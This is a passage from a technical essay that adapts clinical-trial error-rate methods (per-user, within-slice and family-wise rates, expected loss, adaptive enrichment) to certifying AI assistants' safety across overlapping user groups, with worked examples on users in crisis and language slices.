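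The prevalence bound is tighter than the claim-count bound only when a stratum has more than 1/|J| of all users. A stratum in five slices, for example, would need more than a fifth of all users. The published inequality is reversed, apparently by mistake. For small strata, only the claim-count bound is useful, and it gets looser with each added claim.

### People in crisis

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users, so the same share would be about 1.35 million people a week. For this group, the prevalence bound is 5% divided by 0.15%, or 3,333%.

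A better estimate of the share is unlikely to change this. OpenAI warns that its figures may change materially, partly because its detection system can't catch enough real cases without some false positives. Even if the true share were ten times as large, the bound would still be 333%.

If only the average error rate were limited, the developer of the 20-slice assistant could skip the most important test in the report. Suppose the developer adds a 21st claim, about users who show signs of suicidal planning, and certifies that slice without testing it. If the claim is false, all of these users have a false assurance. That adds only about 0.14 percentage points to the per-user rate, and the developer can bring the rate back to 5% by using 460 prompts instead of 457 in each of the other 20 slices, or 60 more in total.

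A common critical value prevents this, because the developer has to test the 21st slice as strictly as the others. People in crisis then depend on six claims at the 1.02% level and have a risk of 6.0%, compared with 5% for everyone else. They are fairly well protected, but mainly because the other users depend on five claims each, which already forces the developer to test every claim strictly.

That protection nearly disappears when most users depend on a single claim. A developer might make one claim for each language, plus five claims about situations that only people in crisis face, such as long conversations about self-harm. The other 99.85% of users almost entirely determine the critical value, so the developer can test each claim at the 4.97% level with 299 prompts, the same number as with no correction. A person in crisis depends on six of these claims and has a 26% chance of at least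 one false assurance, even though the per-user rate is exactly 5%.

Real claims about sensitive topics would also overlap, though probably less neatly than this. OpenAI's risk categories already overlap, since the same person may talk about self-harm and also depend emotionally on the model.

### A drug trial with a 1% stratum

Brannath and colleagues work through a similar case with a per-user target of 2.5%. They imagine a trial of one drug in three *nested* populations, each contained in the one before. An AI developer's user groups would be nested in the same way if it made separate claims about all users, under-18s, and under-18s in crisis.

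| Stratum | Share of patients | Claims that apply | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest population only | 75% | 1 | 2.1% |
| Largest and middle populations | 24% | 2 | 3.8% |
| All three populations | 1% | 3 | 5.7% |

The average is 2.5%, as intended, but patients in the smallest population have more than twice that risk. Their risk is still below the claim-count bound of 7.5% because the three tests share patients, so the tests' errors sometimes coincide.

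Brannath and colleagues also prove that a very small stratum's error rate is close to what it would be if the trial had ignored that stratum when choosing the critical value. In this example, the 1% stratum has an error rate of 5.66% when it is included and 5.72% when it is ignored, so how strictly the trial tests the drug for this group depends almost entirely on the other 99% of patients.

### Adding a group that is easy to certify

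A claim about somebody else can also raise a user's risk. Luschei and Brannath start from their earlier trial with two overlapping populations and three equal strata, where a 2.5% target gave a critical value of 2.06. At that value, a random patient in the first population has a 2.8% chance of being affected by a false claim.

They then add a third population that overlaps with neither of the others and contains 75% of all patients. Each of the original strata shrinks from a third of the total to a twelfth. Patients in the new population depend on only one claim, so their risk is below the average, and the trial can relax its critical value to 1.99 without exceeding 2.5% overall. The risk in the first population rises from 2.8% to 3.3%, although neither the treatment nor the patients there have changed.

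Luschei and Brannath warn that this leaves room for misuse. For an AI developer, the gain could be much larger than in their example. Suppose the developer of the 20-slice assistant also sells a coding tool, whose users make up 90% of all covered users, don't use the assistant, and depend on one claim each. By putting both products in one report, the developer can test every claim at the 3.66% level instead of 1.02%. The assistant then needs 330 prompts per slice instead of 457, but each assistant user's risk rises from 5% to 17%.

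Even if the coding tool is certain to pass, it loosens the other tests as much as a doubtful case would, because the calculation assumes that every slice is at its limit. A developer could loosen the tests by accident if it combines the reports for two products or if one of them grows quickly. An auditor can check for this by recalculating the per-user rate for the assistant's users alone.

### Moving risk from one group to another

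If the developer may use a different critical value for each slice, it can lower one group's risk by raising another's. Luschei and Brannath consider two non-overlapping populations of equal size. Testing both at level α gives a per-user rate of α, and so does testing one at 1.5α and the other at 0.5α.

With a 5% target, those levels are 7.5% and 2.5%. A zero-failure test takes 258 prompts at 7.5% and 368 at 2.5%, for a total of 626. Testing both groups at 5% would take 598, so the unequal levels require 28 more prompts overall. But they save 41 prompts in the group tested at 7.5%, and a developer might well accept that trade if realistic prompts from that group were hard to find.

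Brannath and colleagues mention a respectable reason for unequal levels, which is that a trial might test small populations more leniently to give effective treatments for them a better chance of success. They decide against it because patients in small strata already tend to bear more of the error, and recommend one critical value for all populations. However, a trial with unequal levels can still satisfy the definition of per-user control. Luschei and Brannath think it is hard to justify giving patients with one type of cancer a risk above the target just because patients with another type get a stricter test.

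### An average inside each slice

Their main remedy is to make the limit apply to each slice's own users. The *within-slice error rate*, which Luschei and Brannath call the PWER over the populations (PWER-P), is the highest per-user rate in any slice:

```
Rate inside slice i = [ Σ π(J) × P(false assurance for at least one slice in J) ] / share of users in slice i

PWER-P = the largest of these rates
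```

The sum covers only the strata inside slice i, but it still counts false assurances for other slices if they affect users in slice i. For example, the rate for under-18s includes the risk that the medical claim falsely reassures a teenager who asks medical questions.

Averaging within a slice gives more weight to users in the overlap than averaging over all covered users does. In the two-slice example, suppose under-18s and medical questions are equally large slices, 20% of covered users belong to both, and the developer uses separate prompts for each slice. Users in the overlap are a fifth of all covered users but a third of each slice, so their higher risk counts for more in the slice's average.

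| Error rate held at 5% | Level for each claim | Prompts per slice | Average risk inside each slice | Risk in the overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-user rate (PWER) | 4.20% | 316 | 5.5% | 8.2% |
| Within-slice rate (PWER-P) | 3.79% | 326 | 5.0% | 7.4% |
| Family-wise rate (FWER) | 2.53% | 366 | 3.4% | 5.0% |

Ten more prompts per slice are enough to bring the average error rate down to 5% for under-18s and for medical users. The rate for users in both groups stays above 5%, because the new limit still applies to the average over everyone in a slice.

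This limit removes the benefit of adding the coding tool. The assistant's slices contain none of the tool's users, so the developer must test those slices at the 1.02% level whatever else is in the report. The developer can test the coding tool separately at 5%, with 299 prompts, but can no longer move risk between separate groups, because no group's own rate may exceed 5%.

The largest change is for people in crisis, if the developer treats them as a separate slice. In the example with one claim per language and five claims about crises, their 26% risk has to fall to 5%. If every test uses the same critical value, each needs 475 prompts instead of 299, or 11,875 in total with 20 languages. Using different critical values can reduce that total. For example, the developer could test the language claims at 2.5% with 368 prompts each and the crisis claims at about 0.52% with 524 prompts each.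 This takes 9,980 prompts and still keeps the rate for every slice at or below 5%.

### Combinations of slices

A stricter version, the PWER over population unions (PWER-U), applies the same cap to every union of slices. A union contains everyone in at least one of the chosen slices, such as all users who are under 18 or ask medical questions. Luschei and Brannath suggest PWER-U for *adaptive enrichment* trials, which can narrow their focus to particular subgroups partway through, so investigators do not know at the start which populations their final claims will cover. An AI developer that might later merge several slices into one category of vulnerable users would face a similar uncertainty.

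A union of overlapping populations can have a higher error rate than any of the populations in it. In Luschei and Brannath's example with three populations, 42% of patients belong only to the second population and have a lower risk because they depend on a single test. The union of the first and third populations excludes only these patients. Its error rate is 4.88%, compared with at most 4.76% in any single population and 4.34% overall. Luschei and Brannath had to choose unequal critical values specially to produce even this small difference.

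For any fixed set of tests, PWER-P is at most PWER-U, and PWER-U is at most the family-wise rate. The ordinary per-user rate is also at most PWER-U, because all the slices together are one of the unions. To guarantee that the ordinary rate is at most PWER-P, Luschei and Brannath must also assume that users in more slices have an error rate at least as high as users in fewer slices.

That condition always holds with two slices, but it can fail with more. Three claims tested on nearly the same prompts tend to be wrong together, so a user who depends on all three may have a lower risk than someone who depends on two claims tested separately. In one set of 10,000 simulated trials with four populations, the condition failed 1,701 times. But controlling the ordinary per-user rate did not give a lower worst stratum rate than controlling PWER-P in any of the simulations.

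### What the extra protection costs

Luschei and Brannath simulated 10,000 trials with three overlapping populations, a different treatment for each, and a 2.5% target. Compared with no correction, controlling the per-user rate multiplied the required sample size by 1.14 on average, controlling PWER-P by 1.23, and controlling the family-wise rate by 1.32. Switching from the per-user rate to PWER-P therefore loses about half of the sample-size saving over family-wise control. PWER-U gave the same results as PWER-P.

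The number of extra patients PWER-P requires varies with the overlaps between groups. Across the simulated trials, it required 1% to 32% more patients than no correction. Luschei and Brannath also applied the method to resampled data from a sepsis trial, with two overlapping groups defined by blood tests. In that analysis, the critical values for PWER-P were somewhat closer to those for the per-user rate than to those for the family-wise rate.

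They also recorded the error rate in the worst-affected stratum of each simulated trial. The next table shows the results when all populations receive the same treatment, again with a 2.5% target.

| Populations | PWER control: mean worst rate | PWER control: highest | PWER-P control: mean worst rate | PWER-P control: highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.8% | 4.9% | 3.0% | 4.9% |
| 3 | 4.5% | 7.3% | 3.3% | 7.2% |
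| 4 | 4.8% | 9.4% | 3.5% | 7.9% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 10.3% | 3.7% | 8.5% |

In earlier simulations with up to eight populations, Luschei and Brannath found that the worst stratum rate under per-user control was on average no more than twice the target. The means in the table are also within that limit, but patients in a particular trial can face a much higher rate. With five populations, the worst stratum in one simulated trial had a rate of 10.3%, more than four times the target.

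PWER-P lowers the mean considerably but lowers the extreme cases much less, and with two populations it hardly changes the highest rate. A stratum that is a tiny part of every slice it belongs to has almost no effect on any slice's average. If only 0.15% of the users in each of two slices are in the overlap, and the developer tests the slices on separate prompts, controlling PWER-P at 5% still leaves users in the overlap with a risk of almost 10%.

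The within-slice rate is also harder to control when the developer has to estimate the prevalences. In Luschei and Brannath's simulations with three populations and 2,000 patients, the true per-user rate stayed between 2.4% and 2.6%, while the true PWER-P ranged from 1.2% to 3.7%. The PWER-P was on target on average, but its highest values barely fell as the sample grew from 500 patients to 2,000. Very small populations are the likely cause. A sample may contain only a few of their members, and the average inside the population is then estimated from how those few are spread over its strata. A random sample of 2,000 weekly ChatGPT users would contain about three people with signs of suicidal planning, but a developer could take a much larger sample from its logs.

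### Nested slices

When slices are nested, PWER-P and PWER-U both equal the family-wise rate. In the drug trial with three nested populations, all three claims apply to every patient in the smallest one, so any false claim affects all of those patients. The average risk in that population is therefore the family-wise rate. PWER-P is the highest rate in any population, so it can't be lower than this, and neither PWER-P nor PWER-U can be higher than the family-wise rate.

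Protecting the 1% stratum in that trial would then require many more patients. By the sample-size formula given earlier, per-user control requires about 6% more patients than no correction, and PWER-P would require about 30% more. Luschei and Brannath suggest that the ordinary per-user rate may be the better choice for nested populations. Using it keeps the trial small but leaves the 1% stratum with its 5.7% error rate.

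The same thing happens when a developer with two overlapping slices adds a third slice for the overlap. Suppose it certifies under-18s, medical questions, and under-18s who ask medical questions. All three claims apply to everyone in the third slice, so its within-slice rate is the family-wise rate. The protection PWER-P gives a small group therefore depends on whether the developer names that group as a slice, and a developer that wants smaller tests has a reason not to name it.

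### Capping or testing every stratum

A regulator could avoid this dependence on named slices by capping the error rate in every stratum. For the 20-slice assistant, this would require no extra prompts, because every user depends on five claims and no stratum's error rate exceeds 5% with 457 prompts per slice. But if even one user belongs to every slice, the cap amounts to family-wise control. Luschei and Brannath also object that the cap ignores prevalence, so a stratum of ten people can determine the critical value for millions.

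Testing each stratum separately would give every user a claim about people in exactly the same slices, and because strata don't overlap, per-user control would need no correction for multiple testing. But this can require many more tests. Five overlapping slices can form 31 strata. With 31, a trial of 500 patients would average 16 per stratum. The 20-slice assistant has up to 1,024 strata, and testing that many with 299 prompts each would take 306,176 prompts, compared with 9,140 for the slices. To get 299 prompts from a stratum with 0.01% of users, the developer would have to draw about three million at random or oversample that group.

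A less demanding safeguard is to calculate the worst stratum rate before running the tests, which Luschei and Brannath recommend for every trial design. When the tests are independent and all use the same level *a*, the worst rate is 1 − (1 − *a*)ᵏ, where *k* is the largest number of claims that apply to any one user. This calculation requires no further usage data. In the example with one claim per language and five about crises, the developer would have found the 26% rate before writing any prompts.

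## Whether the average user is the right standard

If 20 companies each sold an assistant in one language and each ran one safety test at the 5% level, nobody would ask the Hindi company to use a stricter test because a Spanish company exists. If a single company sold the assistant in all 20 languages and ran the same 20 tests, each user would still depend on one test with a 5% error rate, but family-wise control would require 594 prompts per language instead of 299. Defenders of the per-user rate think that putting the results in one report does not justify the extra prompts.

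### The argument from separate trials

Brannath and colleagues take this argument from drug trials, and US regulators largely accept it. The FDA's *Master Protocols for Drug and Biological Product Development* (2026) covers umbrella trials, *basket trials* (one drug tested in several diseases or disease subtypes) and *platform trials* (drugs enter and leave over time). The agency generally doesn't recommend controlling the family-wise rate across the drugs in such a trial, or across the diseases in a trial of one drug. Each drug or disease poses a distinct question, which companies would normally study in a separate trial without correction. The expected number of false positives is also the same whether the results appear in one report or in 20.

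Correcting anyway can hide true results. With 299 prompts per language and a true unsafe rate of 0.1%, the company would certify about 15 of the 20 languages without the correction and none with it. Missing true results is a serious problem in the trials Brannath and colleagues have in mind, such as those for childhood cancers, where there may be no more patients to recruit. An AI developer can usually avoid the problem by writing more prompts.

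Stallard, Todd and colleagues (2019), in *On the need to adjust for multiplicity in confirmatory clinical trials*, accept the argument from separate trials only when each patient group gets a different drug. They would correct for multiplicity when a company tests the same drug in several groups, because each group is another chance to claim that the drug works. One trial of the cancer drug imatinib covered 40 types of cancer. An AI model tested in 20 languages is more like that trial than like 20 unrelated drugs, because it is one product with 20 chances to pass.

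The FDA explicitly advises against correction when one drug is tested in several diseases, but it wants family-wise control across several doses or formulations of the same drug. The AI equivalent would be a developer that tests five versions of a model on under-18s and releases whichever ones pass. If all five are exactly at the limit and the tests are independent, there is a 23% chance that at least one passes. Every error would affect the same under-18s, so controlling either the family-wise or the per-user error rate requires a correction.

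For the 20 languages, the answer depends on what a certificate allows the developer to do. If the developer may offer the assistant only in certified languages, a false certificate for Hindi affects only Hindi speakers, so the argument from separate trials holds. But if one certificate is enough to advertise the whole product as "certified safe", every test is another chance to earn a label that all users will see, and Stallard's principle applies. The per-user rate then gives the same answer as the family-wise rate, provided the developer counts everyone who relies on the label as affected.

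### What trials do and what regulators ask for

Trials rarely control the family-wise rate across patient groups. Ouma, Wason and colleagues (2022), in *Design and analysis of umbrella trials*, reviewed 38 umbrella trials, most at an early stage of drug development. Thirteen reported controlling an error rate, one had no such control, and the other 24 did not make clear whether they had any. Of the 13, 12 controlled errors separately for each hypothesis and only two controlled the family-wise rate. Ouma and colleagues knew of no real trial that had used the per-user rate.

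The "master protocol-wise error rate", from a 2020 paper by Collignon and colleagues, is the probability of declaring at least one part of a trial successful when no part is. It covers only the case in which every drug fails, so limiting it gives only weak control of the family-wise rate.

Common practice is a weak argument for skipping the correction, because investigators seldom explain their choice. In a review of publicly funded British trials with several treatment arms, *Multiplicity adjustment approaches in publicly funded multi-arm trials* found that most did not adjust for the number of treatments and that 38% did not mention the issue. Molloy, White and colleagues (2022), in *Multiplicity adjustments in parallel-group multi-arm trials sharing a control group*, argue that trials of distinct treatments shouldn't have to adjust, but want regulators and journals to say so clearly.

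European regulators decide case by case. *The use of complex clinical trials* (Nguyen, Kästel and colleagues, 2026) examined 29 trials whose developers had asked the European Medicines Agency (EMA) for advice. Only five planned to correct for having several arms, and regulators endorsed all five plans. None of the eight basket trials planned a correction. Regulators accepted this in five and did not comment on the other three. Their conditions were that the patient groups be independent, clearly defined and non-overlapping, and that the decision about each group not depend on the results for the others. Regulators were more critical of umbrella trials, raising concerns about three of the eight confirmatory ones that proposed no correction.

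Stallard and colleagues recommend nearly the reverse, correcting in basket trials but not in umbrella trials. The disagreement may be partly about definitions. Nguyen and colleagues call any trial of several treatments for one disease an umbrella trial, even if it tests closely related drugs in the same patients. Stallard and colleagues mean a trial that tests a different drug in each separate group. Under the European conditions, an AI developer could probably skip the correction for 20 languages with one user group each. It couldn't skip the correction for under-18s and medical questions, because those slices overlap.

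Drug trials can sometimes remove the overlap between groups. Eight of the 38 trials in the review by Ouma and colleagues had overlapping groups, and some of these ranked the biomarkers so that each patient counted toward only one group. An AI developer could likewise assign each test prompt to only one group, but a teenager who asks medical questions in Spanish would still depend on the safety claims for teenagers, for medical questions and for Spanish.

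The rules are unsettled. The FDA document is a nonbinding draft from June 2026, and its section on multiplicity doesn't mention the per-user rate. Al-Faruque (2026) reported in *Industry, patient groups seek changes to FDA's revised master protocols guidance* that industry and patient groups had asked for changes by the end of August, and that two industry groups wanted the draft to match other countries' rules more closely. EMA's *Concept paper on platform trials* scheduled draft guidance, including on type I errors, for March 2024, but the agency's *Platform trials* web page still described that guidance as needed in August 2026. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which writes joint guidelines for drug regulators, released *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), which covers trials that change partway through, for public consultation in June 2025. Luschei and Brannath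 still describe the family-wise rate as the most widely accepted standard for confirmatory trials.

### How many people one mistake reaches

An average does not show whether errors affect a few people often or everyone occasionally. For example, one developer might make a single claim covering all its users, while another makes 20 claims, each about a separate group of users, all equal in size. We assume that every claim has a 5% chance of being a false assurance and that the tests are independent.

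| | One claim about everyone | 20 claims about separate slices |
|---|---|---|
| Per-user error rate | 5% | 5% |
| Chance that somebody is falsely assured | 5% | 64% |
| Chance that at least a quarter of users are | 5% | 0.26% |
| Chance that everybody is | 5% | about 1 in 10²⁶ |

A regulator that has to answer for every false certificate would prefer the single claim, while one that mainly fears a failure affecting most of the population would much prefer the 20 separate claims. The per-user rate is the same for both developers. The family-wise rate differs between them, but it doesn't reflect how many users a false claim would mislead, so a 5% chance of misleading everyone counts the same as a 5% chance of misleading one small group.

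The 64% figure is the main argument for family-wise control. One developer makes all 20 claims, and a regulator that approves the report vouches for all of them. The FDA's arithmetic suggests that a regulator approving 20 reports from 20 companies would pass just as many false claims, but people read a single report differently. *Correcting for multiple-testing in multi-arm trials* points out that investigators usually publish all the arms of a trial in one paper and interpret the treatments relative to each other. Readers of an AI safety report will also compare slices, and a school choosing an assistant may give most weight to whichever result looks best.

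Errors are also more likely to occur together if the tests share data. Suppose a trial compares two useless drugs with the same control group, tests each at the 2.5% level, and puts equal numbers of patients in all three arms. Compared with two separate trials, the chance of at least one false success falls from 4.9% to about 4.5%, but the chance of two rises from 0.06% to about 0.46%, because both drugs look good if the control patients happen to do badly. The FDA therefore asks companies to consider how many errors could occur together, and suggests enlarging the control group to make joint errors less likely.

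In *The statistical design and analysis of pandemic platform trials*, Lindsell, Shotwell and colleagues (2024) discuss this problem, drawing on 11 US trial protocols for COVID-19 treatments. They acknowledge that one false success makes another more likely when drugs share a control group. They still consider each drug's overall error rate more important, because regulators decide on each drug separately. That is reasonable for a patient who will take one of the drugs, but less so for a regulator worried about how many people could be misled at once.

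AI tests often share more than a control group. A developer may translate one set of prompts into 20 languages and mark all the responses with one automated grader. If it calibrates the grader on a small sample of human-checked responses, an unlucky sample could make every language look safer than it is. The 20 claims would then behave more like the single claim in the table. By analogy with the FDA's advice, the developer should have people check more responses than it would need to calibrate a grader for any one language. This would make a failure across many languages less likely, though it would not lower the per-user rate when the slices are separate and each test stays at 5%.

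At the rate of use OpenAI reports for ChatGPT, a false assurance about medical questions would reach about 200 million people within a week of its release. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can correct the model for all of them at once, which is faster than recalling a drug. But somebody has to notice the problem first, and a certificate gives people less reason to look for problems.

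### Where the comparison with medicine breaks down

The FDA's advice against correction is about tests of whether a drug works. The agency treats safety separately, requiring a company to show that a drug's benefits outweigh its risks for a particular use, based on data from many trials and laboratory studies. An AI developer therefore can't cite this advice to justify skipping the correction for safety claims. A false claim of safety can also expose people to the harm that the test was meant to rule out, whereas patients given a drug wrongly declared effective get a treatment that doesn't help them.

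Certification also has less effect on who uses an AI assistant than a trial result has on who gets a drug. Brannath and colleagues assume the worst case, in which every patient in a population gets the drug once the trial succeeds there. If the trial fails, patients stay on the existing treatment. Most people who use an AI assistant will use it whether or not the developer certifies it for their group. A false assurance hurts them mainly by changing what others do, such as when a parent stops supervising or the developer removes a safeguard. For the same reason, withholding a certificate protects users only if somebody acts on its absence.

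Doctors sometimes prescribe drugs *off-label*, for patients or conditions outside the approved use. Brannath and colleagues state that the per-user rate doesn't account for such use. AI models have no prescriber, and anyone can type a medical question into a coding assistant. The per-user rate leaves out users who belong to no tested slice. Counting them as people without a false assurance would be worse. If they made up 10% of users, it would lower a rate of 5% to 4.5% even though nobody had tested the model for them. A developer that knows teenagers use its adult product could count them as relying on the adult claims, but those claims would still be based on tests with adult prompts.

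Users can also move toward the slices that a developer certifies. People may start asking an assistant about their health because its developer has certified it for medical questions, whereas a patient doesn't acquire a biomarker because a drug for it is approved. In the example with 20 separate slices, suppose each certificate doubles the number of users in its slice. If every slice is at its limit, the per-user rate rises from 5% to about 9%, because false certificates attract users to slices that shouldn't have been certified. The family-wise rate stays at 64% because it doesn't depend on how users are distributed among the slices. A developer that relies on the per-user rate should therefore recalculate it with the users it expects after publishing the claims.

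The largest difference concerns people who never use the model. Suppose 0.1% of users ask for help with cyberattacks. A false assurance that the model refuses such requests adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the per-user rate. But the victims are the people and companies those users attack, and they may far outnumber the attackers. More information about users would not fix this, because the average is taken over the wrong population. The family-wise rate gives this claim the same weight as any other, but it also ignores the number of victims.

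Some harms to society grow faster than the number of users affected. An assistant that gives 100 people the wrong voting date probably won't change an election, but one that gives it to ten million might. For harms like this, a 5% chance of misleading everyone is much worse than misleading 5% of users for certain, although the per-user rate is 5% in both cases.

### Weighting errors by their cost

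A developer can address several of these problems by deciding how bad each combination of errors would be. Maurer, Bretz and Xun (2023), in *Optimal test Procedures for Multiple Hypotheses Controlling the Familywise Expected Loss*, propose such a method for drug trials. They assign a loss to each incorrect decision and scale the losses so that the largest possible total is 1. The *family-wise expected loss* is the average loss over many repetitions of the study. For safety claims, it can be written as:

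```
Expected loss = Σ loss(E) × P(the false assurances are exactly those in E)
```

Here E is a set of slices, and the sum covers every possible set. The developer keeps the expected loss at or below a target, such as 5%, whatever the true unsafe rates are. Different losses produce different error rates:

| Loss when the slices in E have false assurances | Resulting error rate |
|---|---|
| 1 if E contains any slice at all | Family-wise error rate |
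| Number of slices in E, divided by the number of claims | Average number of false assurances per claim |
| Share of covered users who belong to at least one slice in E | Per-user error rate |

Maurer and colleagues derive the first two. They also suggest making the loss from each error proportional to the size of the patient group, which gives exactly the per-user rate because their groups do not overlap. They make the argument from separate trials too, noting that if a trial succeeds in only one group, regulators may approve the drug only for that group.

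Extending this to overlapping slices requires counting users in the overlap only once, which follows from the definition of the per-user rate. In the earlier example, the under-18 and medical-question slices each contain 60% of covered users, and 20% are in both. Adding the two sizes would give a loss of 1.2 if both claims are false, because it counts the users in the overlap twice. Counting them once gives a loss of 0.6 if one claim is false and 1 if both are. With independent tests and a 5% target, the level for each claim is 4.20%, as before.

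The loss can also reflect severity. Suppose 1% of users are in crisis, the other 99% form a separate slice, and each slice has one claim. If every user counts equally, the developer could again skip the test for the crisis slice and still meet a 5% target by testing the other slice at about 4.0%. If a false assurance is 50 times as bad for someone in crisis, the crisis slice accounts for 34% of the maximum loss, so certifying it without a test would far exceed the target. Any weight above about five would be enough to prevent the developer from skipping the test.

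Even with these weights, the developer can trade one group's risk for another's. With the weight of 50, a developer that tests the crisis slice at 1% could test the other slice at 7.0%. A separate cap on each slice's risk would prevent this. The method also doesn't account for how far a slice is above its limit, so a true unsafe rate of 1.1% counts the same as one of 20%. This matters less in practice because a slice with a rate of 20% has almost no chance of passing a 300-prompt test.

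For claims about cyberattacks, the loss could count likely victims instead of users. For election misinformation, the loss could grow with the square of the share of users affected. In the earlier comparison, this squared loss averages 5% for the single claim and 0.5% for the 20 separate claims, although the per-user rate is the same in both cases.

Somebody has to choose these losses, and a developer has an interest in setting them low for the slices that are hardest to certify. Maurer and colleagues make the task somewhat easier by separating losses from benefits. The developer first limits the expected loss, then looks for the tests that certify the most within that limit, so nobody has to decide how many correct certificates would make up for a false one. People still have to agree on how much worse one false certificate is than another.

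A developer that keeps the family-wise rate at 5% also keeps the expected loss at or below 5% of its maximum, whether a parent, a regulator or a potential victim chooses the losses. On a scale from 0 to 1, each loss is zero when there are no false assurances and at most 1 when there are some, so the expected loss can't exceed the family-wise rate. Maurer and colleagues show this for losses that add up across claims, and the same reasoning works for any loss on this scale. This limit is a better reason for family-wise control than the idea that every false claim is equally bad. It doesn't make 5% acceptable for every harm, because 5% of a catastrophic loss may still be far too much.

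### When each error rate fits

None of the work on drug trials described here sets conditions for AI models, so the following table is an inference from its arguments.

| How people will use the claims | What to control | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The developer releases the model only if every slice passes | Each test at 5%, as a joint claim | One failed test is enough to stop the release |
| One certificate or summary vouches for the whole product | Family-wise rate | Any false assurance misleads everyone who relies on it |
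| Each certificate applies only to its own slice, and any harm stays with that slice's users | Per-user rate, with a cap for each slice | Errors in other slices don't affect the user |
| Harm reaches people who aren't users, or grows faster than the number of users affected | Expected loss if people agree on the weights, otherwise the family-wise rate | An average over users leaves out much of the harm |

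The third row also requires the developer to know roughly who its users are and how they will respond to the certificates. A developer that doesn't know this can control the family-wise rate instead, which doesn't depend on the user mix.

A single report can use both error rates. A developer might make 20 claims about languages and three about wider harms (cyberattacks, weapons and election misinformation). It could limit the family-wise rate for those three, the chance of any false assurance about them, to 1% and the per-user rate for the language claims to 4%. The per-user rate for the whole report would then be at most 5%. With one language per user and zero-failure tests, the developer would need 321 prompts for each language instead of 299, and 568 for each of the other three claims if it divided the 1% equally among them.

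## Collecting enough data on small and vulnerable groups

A developer needs enough prompts from every slice, whichever error rate it controls. A random sample would need about 15,000 prompts to include 299 from a group that makes up 2% of users. Researchers running drug trials have the same problem with rare biomarkers. They often use *enrichment*, which means recruiting extra patients from a chosen subgroup, or recruiting only from that subgroup.

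### Choosing which patients to study

FDA's *Enrichment Strategies for Clinical Trials to Support Determination of Effectiveness* (2019) gives the example of a drug that works only in the 25% of patients who have a certain marker. In a trial of all patients, the average benefit is a quarter as large as in marker-positive patients. Halving an effect quadruples the number of patients needed, so this trial needs 16 times as many as one restricted to marker-positive patients.

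The HERA trial restricted entry in this way, testing the drug trastuzumab only in women whose breast cancers had high levels of the protein HER2, as 15–25% of breast cancers do. Tu and Renfro (2024), in *Latest Developments in “Adaptive Enrichment” Clinical Trial Designs in Oncology*, point out that such a trial can't show whether the excluded patients would also benefit. In a separate trial, B-47, trastuzumab had no effect in patients with low HER2.

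Investigators can instead enroll everyone and test the drug's effect in both the marker-positive group and the whole population, splitting the allowed type I error between the two tests. The FDA encourages including some marker-negative patients unless there is already good reason to think the drug won't help them.

The adaptive enrichment trials mentioned earlier begin with all patients and choose which group to recruit after an interim look at the results. *Biomarker-Guided Adaptive Trial Designs in Phase II and Phase III* describes a 2007 version that checks whether the drug is promising enough in marker-negative patients to keep recruiting them. The interim look can also end a trial, as it did in MICRO, a colorectal cancer trial, when the results showed that none of the biomarkers predicted who would benefit and that the drug was not working overall. Tu and Renfro caution that the trial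 may have been too small to detect modest differences between groups.

### A two-stage trial, step by step

*A pragmatic adaptive enrichment design for selecting the right target population* (Nguyen Duc, Heinzmann and colleagues, 2020) describes the IMpassion031 trial, which tested whether adding the drug atezolizumab to chemotherapy made patients with an aggressive form of early breast cancer more likely to have no invasive cancer left at surgery. The trial began with a conventional design and enrolled 205 patients. Then another trial suggested that the drug might work better in tumors with the protein PD-L1, which about 47% of these patients were expected to have. The investigators switched to an adaptive design before anyone had seen results by treatment.

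They could not just pool the patients from both stages, because a group that did well by luck in the first stage would be more likely to be chosen for the second, and that luck would also count toward the final result. The following example, with invented p-values, shows how the new design avoids this with an overall error rate of 2.5%.

1. Calculate first-stage p-values for all patients and for PD-L1-positive patients. Suppose they are 0.06 and 0.02.
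2. Test the joint hypothesis that the drug helps neither population. The *Simes test* uses twice the smaller p-value or the larger p-value, whichever is lower. Here that is 0.04.
3. Stop and claim a benefit for a population if its own p-value and the joint p-value are both at or below 1.25%. Here the joint p-value is too high.
4. Otherwise, decide whom to recruit next. PD-L1-positive patients remain a target if their observed benefit is at least 12 percentage points. The whole population remains one if the benefit among PD-L1-negative patients is at least 10 points. The p-values above correspond to benefits of roughly 21 and 2 points, so the trial continues with PD-L1-positive patients only.
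5. Recruit 120 more patients and calculate a p-value from them alone. Suppose it is 0.10.
6. Convert the p-values from each stage into normal scores, z₁ and z₂, and combine them:

```
Combined score = √(205/325) × z₁ + √(120/325) × z₂
```

7. Convert the combined scores back into p-values, and claim a benefit if both are at or below 1.84%. They are 0.8% for PD-L1-positive patients and 1.5% for the joint hypothesis, so the trial succeeds.

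If the second-stage p-value had been 0.15, the combined p-values would have been 1.2% for PD-L1-positive patients and 2.2% for the joint hypothesis. The first would still have passed but the second would not, so the trial would have failed. Closed testing requires both to pass because the investigators had two populations to choose from.

The combination test is valid because the second-stage p-value comes only from new patients. If the drug doesn't work in the chosen group, the first-stage results don't make a low second-stage p-value any more likely. The investigators also fix the weights in advance, so they can't give more weight to whichever stage had the better result. The error rate therefore stays controlled however they choose the group, and a poor choice only reduces power. *Seamless phase II/III clinical trials using early outcomes* (2019) pairs the same two methods for trials that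 select among treatments, so a developer could use them to choose among versions of a model.

Nguyen Duc and colleagues simulated the original and adaptive designs, assuming a true benefit of 20 points for PD-L1-positive patients.

| True benefit for PD-L1-negative patients | Power, original design | Power, adaptive design |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 79% | 88% |
| 12 points | 57% | 76% |
| 4 points | 35% | 67% |

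The comparison makes the adaptive design look better than it should, because that design can recruit 120 more patients. If the benefit is 20 points for everyone, the adaptive design has a 64% chance of success after its first stage, compared with 79% for the original design with about the same number of patients.

The trial eventually included 333 patients. ESMO Daily Reporter, a cancer conference's news outlet, reported that 57.6% of those who received atezolizumab had no invasive cancer left, compared with 41.1% on placebo. The p-value was 0.0044, below the threshold of 0.0184 planned for the final analysis. The 16.5-point difference was enough for the whole population. But if both populations had stayed in the trial, the design would have required a difference of about 17 to 20 points in the smaller group of PD-L1-positive patients, even though the trial had been redesigned around them.

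### What an enriched trial can claim

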